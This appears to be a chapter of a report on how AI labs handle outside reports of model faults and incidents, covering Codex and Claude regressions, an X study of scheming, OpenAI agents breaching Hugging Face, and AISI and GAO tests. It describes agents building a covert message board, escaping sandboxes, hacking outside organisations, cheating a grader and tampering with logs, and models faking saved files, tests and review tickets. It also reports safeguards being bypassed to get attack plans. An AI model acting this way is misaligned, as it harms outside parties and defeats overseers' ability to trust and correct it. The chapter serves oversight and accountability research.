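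*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) gives the Codex team's account of how OpenAI investigated reports of changed behaviour. OpenAI's usage figures and its staff's own experience showed no immediate sign of trouble, but it assigned some of its best engineers to the investigation full-time. The team announced its plan on 24 October and the next day released a better feedback command, which let engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had processed it. OpenAI moved all its employees to the same setup that customers used and was soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. A separate group spent Monday to Friday solely on proposing and testing possible causes.

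The team published its results on 31 October. It had not found one large fault that explained a steady decline, but it had found several smaller ones:

- Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and OpenAI stopped using it.
- Codex summarises a long conversation when it runs out of space. Each further summary in a session made its work less accurate, and more sessions were reaching that point.
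- When an edit to a file failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again, so an interruption could leave the user without it.
- A bug in the way Codex chose tokens made it switch languages in mid-sentence. This affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

The team also listed what it had ruled out, including two months of prompt changes and the web search option, so users who disagreed with the conclusion could see which explanations OpenAI had tested. It noticed that people were connecting more outside tools to Codex, and it found in tests that simpler setups worked better. Some of the decline may therefore have come from changes in how people used the product.

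johnzfitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* describes a fault that the inquiry missed and that had reached users on 1 October. As a security measure, Codex deleted settings that tell other programs where to find their software libraries. It did this at startup, before it began keeping logs. On some machines, programs that Codex launched could no longer find their fast mathematical libraries and used slow ones without warning. In one of johnzfitch's benchmarks, a calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.239.

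OpenAI had compared every version of the Codex program from 0.40 onwards and found no decline, even though the comparison included version 0.43, which introduced the fault. OpenAI's test machines probably didn't have the unusual library layouts that triggered it. The developer filed a report on 8 January 2026 with a cause, steps to reproduce the problem and measurements, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. OpenAI thanked johnzfitch for the investigation in its release notes. The fault affected only some users, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's conclusion that no single large problem was to blame.

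### Claude in August 2025

A definite fault caused the complaints about Claude in August 2025, but most users never encountered it. From 5 August, Anthropic misrouted some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it couldn't distinguish the resulting complaints from the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine change in how it balanced traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped, but Anthropic's engineers did not immediately connect them with the change. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this period had at least one message misrouted.

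By then Anthropic had introduced two other faults. One came from a configuration error on 25 August that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should hardly ever appear. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the answer, or a programmer might get code with an obvious syntax error. Anthropic found the error and reversed it on 2 September, after eight days. The misrouting had much less distinctive symptoms and took 30 days to correct.

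The compiler bug was exposed when Anthropic removed a workaround for an earlier problem. To choose the next token, Claude's servers rank the candidates by probability, and on Google's chips several processors share the work. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so the processors could disagree about which token ranked highest, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding the compiler bug. This bug made approximate top-k, a fast method of finding the most probable tokens, sometimes return completely wrong results, but only for some models and some numbers of simultaneous requests.

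Anthropic says its own tests missed these problems mainly because the tests were too noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A test that scores only the final result can give full marks to a coding agent that makes an error and then corrects it, even though the person watching saw the error and lost time.

Anthropic confirmed two of the faults publicly on 8 September, 34 days after the misrouting began. I Like Kill Nerds' *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) expressed the annoyance of a user who had noticed the decline long before. Willison (2025) noted that Anthropic had already reported separate faults that affected two Opus models for 56.5 hours. The blogger's complaint is only partly fair. Anthropic could hardly have confirmed a cause in the first days, because so few requests were affected, but it could have told users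 in August that it was investigating.

Some users suspected that Anthropic was reducing model quality to save computing power. Anthropic replied that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Unlike OpenAI in its 2023 denial, Anthropic also gave another explanation for what users had seen.

Outside reports remained useful after the first repairs. After Anthropic reversed the compiler change for Claude Haiku 3.5, it noticed complaints about Claude Opus 3 that fitted the same bug, and it reversed the change for that model on 12 September. It also switched to an exact but slightly less efficient method of ranking tokens, and added a check for unexpected characters before each release. It promised to develop more sensitive tests, run them continuously on the systems that serve customers, and build better tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy.

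### Claude Code in spring 2026

Within seven months Anthropic was again investigating complaints it couldn't reproduce. This time the model was the same as before, and the faults were in Claude Code, the software around it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Purpose | Effect on users | In place |
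|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | To end long pauses | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | To resume sessions faster and at lower cost | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool | 26 March to 10 April |
| Word limits in the system prompt | To shorten answers | Worse code | 16 to 20 April |

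The changes caused different symptoms depending on when people used Claude Code and which features they relied on, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). A senior director at the chip company AMD complained on GitHub that Claude could no longer be trusted with difficult engineering work, according to Gaugr, a software firm's blog. Anthropic first acknowledged the reports and said it was investigating, a response Gaugr describes as cautious.

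Anthropic deliberately lowered the reasoning setting after its tests showed slightly worse results but much shorter waits at the lower setting. It explained the change in a message inside the product. Users could raise the setting again, but most didn't, even after Anthropic made it easier to find. Anthropic states in the same post that it never intentionally degrades its models. That claim is defensible, because the model itself had not changed and people had complained about the waits. But Anthropic's decision meant that a customer who opened Claude Code on 5 March got less reasoning than the week before.

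The change to idle sessions contained a bug. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can refer back to why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program deleted it at every turn from then on. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a task, the program deleted the reasoning for that task too. Each deletion also made the servers reprocess text that they would otherwise have stored. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that people were reaching their usage limits too quickly.

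Anthropic's engineers needed more than a week to find this bug. An experiment on the company's internal servers made it harder to reproduce. A separate change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions, so even engineers who tested the public version could miss it. Afterwards Anthropic had two of its models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

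Weeks of internal testing had also shown no harm from the word limits in the system prompt. When Anthropic removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the limits at once. The limits lasted four days, compared with 34 for the reasoning setting, probably because engineers were already looking for this kind of problem.

Willison (2026) concluded from Anthropic's account that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". But none of the changes affected Anthropic's API, so a researcher who monitored Claude through it, as Chauvin and colleagues monitor many models, would have found nothing wrong, and the complaints could easily have looked imaginary.

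Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code and to test every system prompt change on each model. It also promised a longer trial and a gradual release for any change that might make the model less capable. The continuous tests it had promised in September may have helped it rule out the API so quickly, though it doesn't say so. Those tests might not have caught a fault in Claude Code itself. Anthropic says that people who used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online made the repairs possible.

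The cases compare as follows. The companies date the first complaints only roughly, so the days count from when the change reached users.

| Case | Start | First repair | Cause published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | 24 April 2025 | Day 3 | Day 8 |
| Claude misrouting | 5 August 2025 | Day 30 | Day 43 |
| Codex complaints | About 15 September 2025 | During an inquiry announced on day 39 | Day 46, with no single cause |
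| Codex library fault | 1 October 2025 | Day 100 | Day 99, by an outside developer |
| Claude Code reasoning setting | 4 March 2026 | Day 34 | Day 50 |

### Incidents posted on X

In all these cases a lab eventually examined the complaints, but many users just post a picture of what happened and do nothing more. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, searched for such posts on X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. They were looking for *scheming*, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that the developer or user did not intend. They also counted related behaviour, such as openly disobeying an instruction.

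The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, which left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. A score of 5 meant clear evidence of behaviour that looked more like scheming or something related than an ordinary error, even if the evidence was partial or the behaviour minor. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

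Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the minimum to qualify, and 30 scored 7 or more. The only incident that scored 8 involved an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, then published a blog post attacking the volunteer maintainer who rejected it. Other incidents resemble the false test result that fits few of the labs' reporting channels. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 twice reported that it had saved files it had never written to disk, and the user lost the data.

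The researchers checked the scoring on 52 posts. The model's scores agreed slightly better with the consensus of two human reviewers than the reviewers agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests the model scores clear examples reliably, but almost all the posts in the full collection should fail. If the model wrongly passed one in 400 of the 183,420 posts, its errors would account for about 460 of the 895. A check on 52 posts is far too small to rule out an error rate that low, and the researchers manually reviewed mainly high scores and particular behaviours of interest.

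A genuine screenshot can also show an ordinary error. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. In a message quoted by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained that this usually happened when people ran Codex with full access and without its protections. The model tried to change the setting that names the user's main folder to point to a temporary one, then deleted the real folder by mistake. A user who saw only the missing files could not have distinguished this mistake from disobedience. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this problem and instructed the scoring model to classify unclear cases as ordinary errors.

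The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of 1.7. The rise in incidents may mean that agents were misbehaving more often. But companies also released several widely used agents during those months, so more people were giving software the power to delete files or publish code. The researchers can't separate these explanations without knowing how many tasks agents completed normally. They think the true number is almost certainly higher than their count, because many people don't use X, don't recognise the behaviour or can't publish their employer's data.

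Existing collections contain far fewer cases. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their incidents in the AI Incident Database. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases but includes only those in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention.

The study can't show how many of the 698 incidents also reached the developer, because the researchers worked from public posts and did not survey the posters. They believe many users post to ask others whether the behaviour is unusual, a sensible step before filing a report. A public post can also prompt a developer to act. An incident involving the coding company Replit first appeared on X and led the company to change its agent.

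The form of a post limits what a lab can do with it. A shared link leads to the full conversation, which the user cannot alter, so an engineer could start from there. But agents often run in a terminal, where there may be no link to share. A screenshot seldom contains the identifiers an engineer needs to find the session, so someone at the lab has to notice the post and ask the user for them.

One user in the collection seems to have believed they were already dealing with xAI. Over several months, the company's chatbot, Grok, described review queues, ticket numbers and waits of 48 to 72 hours for corrections the user had submitted to Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia. Grok had no access to any such system, but it stated this only when the user challenged it.

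## Case records: affected organisations and outside investigators

Several organisations dealt with AI labs in 2026 from a stronger position than a user who posts a screenshot on X and has to hope that someone at the lab notices it. An organisation that finds an intruder on its own servers has logs to show, and a government agency can publish what it found along with the company's reply.

Not all of these cases concern deployed models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on two OpenAI models under test. One was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could buy, but OpenAI was running it without its usual safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, also switched safeguards off. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested chat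 products in the form available to the public.

### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found the same attack

*Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, reported that an intruder had used a malicious dataset to take over a machine that processes uploads. The intruder then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts. The log contained more than 17,000 events, and the company concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack.

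The company could not tell whose agents were involved in the intrusion. It wrongly suggested that they ran on either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

During the investigation, Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, blocked the requests. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. Hugging Face said it was passing feedback about the blocked requests to the providers, which it did not name.

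OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, it wrote as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Agents had caused the activity by attacking OpenAI's infrastructure, which played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. The responders saw no connection between the two incidents at first.

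The investigation led them to an account on an outside storage service where agents had been keeping stolen material. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while cleaning up after the attack. It had also found the same storage account and the hostname of a server inside OpenAI. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its own agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

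The internal OpenAI hostname was probably the best of these clues, because it is much harder to explain without a link to OpenAI than matching credentials are. Agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, so two unconnected intruders could have held the same ones. It is unclear from the companies' accounts whether Hugging Face found the hostname only after its 16 July disclosure or had it earlier and did not recognise it.

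The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI's announcement came five days after the disclosure. That is fast for an incident whose source the victim could not name. The speed depended on both companies having kept records that the other could check, and on an alert about a separate attack. Without that alert, OpenAI might have gone on thinking of itself only as a possible victim. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

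OpenAI corrected its public account several times afterwards. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that, among other changes, OpenAI added that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services and clarified that its next model, Astra, was not involved. The article argues that such changes do no harm if the company dates them, because readers can then see what it knew at each point.

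### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble long before Hugging Face did. The agents worked in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet, but they could reach a shared server called Artifactory, which supplied software packages. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May agents had also learned to make the server fetch material from the internet for them.

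Around that date an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities, and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

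The agents' heavy use brought the server down on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, reported the vulnerability to JFrog, which develops the server software, and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

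OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers 55 days after an internal team had first seen them behaving this way. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know about the message board at the time or see why the agents' messages mattered.

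These employees had the logs that outside reporters lack and the authority to stop the test. They seem to have treated each event as a server or test fault and fixed that fault. An outside researcher who had reported the same behaviour in June would probably have received the same explanation, with less evidence to dispute it.

On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI's monitors now read the models' written reasoning during training and testing, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. It expects the staff on call to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

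OpenAI's new escalation protocol will specify who decides whether to pause work and whether to notify affected parties. In describing what the protocol covers, OpenAI mentions behaviour that automated monitors or employees detect, but not reports from outsiders. An employee may therefore have to notice an outside report and raise it internally before the protocol applies.

OpenAI also says the monitoring it now runs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible because the agents reasoned openly about their attempts to cheat. But OpenAI improved its methods for finding this behaviour after studying the incident, and a monitor tuned on one attack will usually catch that attack.

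### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their analysis is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own report, which came out the same day.

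OpenAI was able to redact the analysis in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report states that, apart from cases it points out, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to rely on the investigators' word for this, which is better than relying on OpenAI's.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task. They then spent several days working together to make the scoring program accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

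This was a more troubling picture than the early public one. In July, Fortune (2026) had described models looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers to a test, and quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's post-mortem, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Altering logs is more serious than looking up test answers because the agent is also working against the system that is supposed to catch it.

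OpenAI also acknowledges the tampering in its August report. It says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, and that it found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. OpenAI says the outside assessment informed its own analysis, so the two reports can't show which findings it would have reached or published without that assessment.

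The main limit was the period under study, which OpenAI chose. Greenblatt and Fortune give it as 7 to 13 July, while the copy in Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives 26 June to 13 July. Even the longer period leaves out the internal team's observation in May and everything after the attack. No outsider has therefore examined how OpenAI responded to Hugging Face's disclosure, and the account of that response comes from the two companies.

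A commenter on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes, and control over what they publish. The criticism of the terms is fair about the dates. It is less clear that the terms muted the investigators, since one of them later called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

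METR thinks that incidents like this need a much fuller inquiry. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that investigators would first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR says that this could take weeks or months, but that a narrower inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner.

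OpenAI has given its own explanation of the cause. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. ExploitGym's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI examined that claim in its investigation.

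OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they were not meant to touch, and that this probing increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. This explanation fits the evidence OpenAI gives, but an outsider would need the training records to check it.

### Organisations that heard later

Hugging Face learned who its attacker was on the same day OpenAI made the match. The Australian government waited longer in a case involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The access took place on 18 June 2026. OpenAI became aware of it in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, 84 days after the access. In October OpenAI admitted that its response had not been good enough.

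A failure of detection may explain the delay before August, but not the delay after it, because a lab can warn the organisation concerned before it fully understands an incident. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, when it had found some credentials but did not yet know how they had got there, and Hugging Face's reply supplied much of the missing evidence. An early warning to the Australian government might have helped OpenAI's investigation in the same way.

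Google confirmed an incident from May in September, after the press had reported it. The confirmation is therefore weak evidence of how promptly the company would have disclosed the incident on its own.

In *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and discovered that its models had hacked into three organisations. If each incident came from a single run, that is about one run in 47,000. A random check of 500 runs would have had roughly a 1% chance of finding any of them, so only a search on this scale was likely to succeed.

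Anthropic disclosed less about how it decides whom to notify. US congressman Greg Casar wrote to the company about the incidents and received a reply dated 24 August. In a second letter, he again asked for the internal rules on when Anthropic must escalate an incident to its leadership and report it to the government and the affected parties.

### The UK AI Security Institute's findings

AISI tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with internet access and without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the models took 19 actions to try to hack outside parties. These included trying to insert malicious code into an open-source project and creating fake online identities to try to manipulate people. AISI said it had not told the models to avoid the internet.

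OpenAI replied that the tests had "reduced safeguards, under conditions that do not reflect ordinary use". This is true, and OpenAI has some evidence that the conditions matter. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face incident, it found that a model's tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym could fall to less than 1% of its former level when the model ran with the instructions and software that Codex customers use.

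But AISI switched the classifiers off to see what the models would do without them. OpenAI's reply is relevant to how likely a customer is to see such behaviour, but not to what happens when a safeguard fails or an attacker gets around it. That spring, GAO's investigators had got around safeguards on all four products they tested.

AISI was not sure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed that it was in a fictional test. The answer makes no difference to the open-source project's maintainers, but it matters to a lab deciding what to retrain. A model that mistakes the real world for an exercise needs to get better at recognising where it is, which is a less serious problem than knowingly attacking real systems.

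The case is also a warning to evaluators. A tester who gives a model live internet access can cause the kind of incident the test is meant to detect, and must then notify the affected outside parties.

### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

In spring 2026, GAO investigators used ordinary accounts to ask Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for help planning an attack, without telling the companies. They asked two of the products about a bombing and two about an attack on the electrical grid. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO, 2026) reports that all four gave information an attacker could use, each in less than 12 hours. Every product's safeguards reacted at some point, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. GAO did not publish its prompts or say which product gave which answers.

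GAO handled its findings much as a security researcher would under coordinated disclosure. It interviewed officials from the four companies and printed written comments from each company in its report. The report is dated 16 October, and GAO released it on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

The companies' replies appear in more detail in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test, per GAO*, IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* and an Associated Press article on WFTV, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, is called xAI in earlier chapters.

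| Company | Main objections | What it says has changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | GAO did not measure what people could achieve without AI, and gave the products different scenarios; Anthropic could not verify the findings | It has added protections | FedScoop, WFTV, IBTimes UK |
| Google | The tests used earlier models | Its models continue to improve | WFTV |
| OpenAI | GAO did not always separate ChatGPT's contribution from the investigators' own | A newer model refuses more of the same requests | IBTimes UK |
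| SpaceXAI | GAO used paid American accounts, which the company considers lower risk | Getting such content is now significantly harder | FedScoop |

Anthropic is right that to show a chatbot makes an attack easier, a study needs a second group that plans the same attack with ordinary web searches. Anthropic calls the difference between the groups uplift. GAO acknowledged that such a comparison would be useful but said that measuring a speed advantage was outside its scope. It also agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to rank the products.

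None of this undermines GAO's narrower finding that the safeguards failed. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, and said it took the finding seriously.

Its complaint that it could not verify the results is harder to assess. Withholding the prompts from the public is sensible, since they would help a real attacker, but a company needs them to find out what went wrong. OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses, so at least one company could examine the exchanges. Kevin Walsh of GAO also recalled discussing more than 300 prompts with one of the companies, which he did not name. Its representatives pointed out that a third of the answers were harmless, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something safer. Walsh replied that the investigators had still got what they wanted.

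OpenAI's objection about attribution has some basis. The investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, so a reader of a finished plan can't easily tell how much of it a chatbot supplied. GAO replied to OpenAI by pointing to the description of its methods and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

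Google's objection about older models will apply to almost any careful audit, because GAO needed months to check its results with experts and site visits. SpaceXAI's objection is the weakest, because if the company moderates paid American accounts less strictly, an attacker can buy one.

Only OpenAI described a retest. It sent the requests that had produced the 325 responses to its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which generally refused more of them or gave safer answers. OpenAI had judged that three of ChatGPT's responses fell short of its policies, and Astra refused all three requests that had led to them. GAO did not verify this.

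Even if its reported results are accurate, the retest covers only old prompts. GAO's investigators succeeded by changing their approach when a product refused, but a replayed conversation can't adapt to the new model's answers. If OpenAI sent each of the three requests once, three refusals would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. A stronger retest would give GAO's investigators a few more hours with the new model.

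One company suspended an investigator's account after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not determine whether they did so for safety or by mistake. The suspension may mean the company's monitoring worked, but too late to stop the investigator from getting the information. It also shows why researchers without government backing worry about losing their accounts. It is safer for testers to save each exchange outside the product, since the company may remove the chat history.

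GAO normally recommends changes to government agencies, but it made no recommendations here because the products belong to private companies. There is therefore no formal list of fixes to follow up on. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, plans hearings on AI safety in the new Congress.

### OpenAI's misalignment reports and embedded evaluators

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI began publishing cases of misalignment it had found in its own models. It had said earlier that month that standards for such reports were overdue. According to Mother Jones, the company disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning behavior", in which models covered up mistakes, made up data or moved files onto the open internet without permission. Later that month it added that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several American government websites, including two run by the Securities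 and Exchange Commission. OpenAI did not consider any of these interactions a breach.

Some of these cases closely resemble what ordinary users report. A coding assistant that claims to have run tests it never ran, for example, is also hiding what it did or making up a result. OpenAI now considers this kind of behaviour worth publishing when its own staff find it, but it still sends most outside reports of it to a feedback form with no promised reply. The published cases could help outsiders, who can cite OpenAI's description when they report the same behaviour.

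Six cases are a tiny share of the incidents the labs are investigating. Mother Jones cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models got around monitors or other safeguards. Most came from internal safety tests designed to bring out such behaviour, and sources told Axios that they were not known to have caused tangible harm. If only 10,000 of the incidents were OpenAI's, six cases would be 0.06% of them. OpenAI has good reason not to publish thousands of routine test results, but outsiders can't judge its selection unless it also publishes the total and its rule for choosing cases.

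Embedded outside evaluators could check that selection. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. The visit by METR and Redwood took place before these pledges, so it can serve as a baseline for judging them but not as evidence that either company has kept its promise. OpenAI admitted three people for six days, set the dates they could study, and kept the right to redact. An embedded evaluator would improve on this arrangement if they could choose which incidents to examine, see the training records, and publish without the lab's consent.

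The timing of access would matter as much as its depth. OpenAI's outside investigators arrived after the attack and reconstructed it from records. An evaluator present on 26 May, when an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, could have asked why the training run was still going.

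## Why a lab may dismiss or delay a report

Stopping a training run costs a lab time and money, and so does investigating a report that may be wrong. A simple rule from decision theory describes when a lab that considers only its own interests would investigate. It gains from doing so when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the report is right, L is the loss that the lab itself would avoid by acting on it, and c is the cost of investigating.

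### The decision rule

A lab can have a financial reason to close a report that society would gain from investigating, because some of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a report has a 2% chance of being right, an investigation costs $20,000, and acting on a correct report saves the lab $500,000. The lab's expected gain is 2% of $500,000, or $10,000, which is less than the investigation costs, so it closes the report. But if the fault would also cost other people $2 million, for example customers whose data leaks, the investigation is worth 2% of $2.5 million, or $50,000, to society as a whole. With these figures, investigating benefits society if the chance is above 0.8%, but benefits the lab only if it is above 4%.

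Most of c is the time of people who understand the system. Daniel Stenberg founded and leads curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In *The pressure*, he lists the work on a reported flaw: checking the claim, judging its importance, writing a fix, finding out when the flaw arose, writing a public advisory, and discussing all this with the researcher and the rest of his team. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he estimates that assessing an issue takes hours to days. *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source software, gives the same range.

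Two days of work cost $2,400 at an assumed $150 an hour. A lab with $500,000 at stake would gain from investigating any report with more than about a 0.5% chance of being right, so by that rule alone it has little reason to dismiss an ordinary security report. A vague complaint that a model has got worse can cost far more to investigate. At the same rate, $20,000 buys a little over three weeks of one engineer's time, and OpenAI put several of its best engineers on the Codex complaints.

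Stenberg (2026) explains in *ignore the slop* that no law forces the curl project to fix flaws, but that ignoring them would damage its reputation and break support contracts that some of its developers have sold. AI labs also have reputations and contracts to protect, but these are weaker reasons to act when customers are unlikely to learn about the fault.

Publicity raises L. If customers who learned that the lab had ignored a true warning would take away another $600,000 of business, the expected gain in the first example rises to $22,000 and the lab investigates. A false claim can also hurt a lab if nobody answers it. If F is the damage from an unanswered false claim, the left side of the rule becomes

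p × L + (1 − p) × F

If F is only $15,000 and L is again $500,000, the total is $24,700, so the lab has a reason to investigate a report it thinks is almost certainly wrong. The transcription case fits this, since OpenAI explained the fault only after the researcher warned about it publicly.

Liability makes the lab pay for part of other people's losses. In the example, the lab would gain from investigating if it had to pay more than a quarter of the $2 million. But a legal duty that begins only when the lab confirms a problem, as in one reading of California's SB 53, discourages it from investigating.

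A lab may also prefer to wait for further reports because they cost it little. Suppose a second, independent complaint is five times as likely to arrive if the fault is real. If it arrives, the chance that the first report was right rises from 2% to about 9%, and the expected gain rises to about $46,000. Waiting saves the lab money, but users live with any real fault in the meantime. Anthropic's late start on the Claude complaints of August 2025 looks like an example, although the company says it couldn't at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation. A publication deadline makes waiting less attractive because the lab may face publicity after that date.

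### The triage problem

A lab that receives many reports can't investigate each one fully, so someone screens them first. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 reports are real, and the screen passes 18 of them (90%) along with 98 of the other 980 (10%). Engineers then receive 116 reports, of which about 16% are real. For the lab in the first example, each of these reports is worth about $78,000 on average, well above the cost of investigating it.

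Even with this good screen, five out of six reports that reach an engineer are false alarms. The reviewers have closed 884 reports, 882 of them correctly. They seldom hear about the other two unless the reporter persists, so they come to see closing reports as safe.

If the number of reports doubles and the number of real ones stays the same, the lab can either give its engineers more work or screen more strictly. In the last row of this table, a stricter screen passes only 5% of the false reports, but it also passes only 70% of the real ones.

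| Case | Reports sent to engineers | Real reports among them | Real reports closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 reports | 116 | 18 (16%) | 2 |
| 2,000 reports, same screen | 216 | 18 (8%) | 2 |
| 2,000 reports, stricter screen | 113 | 14 (12%) | 6 |

The stricter screen keeps the engineers' workload about the same, but the lab now wrongly closes six real reports, three times as many as before, even though the people who sent them did nothing worse.

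### The flood of AI-written reports

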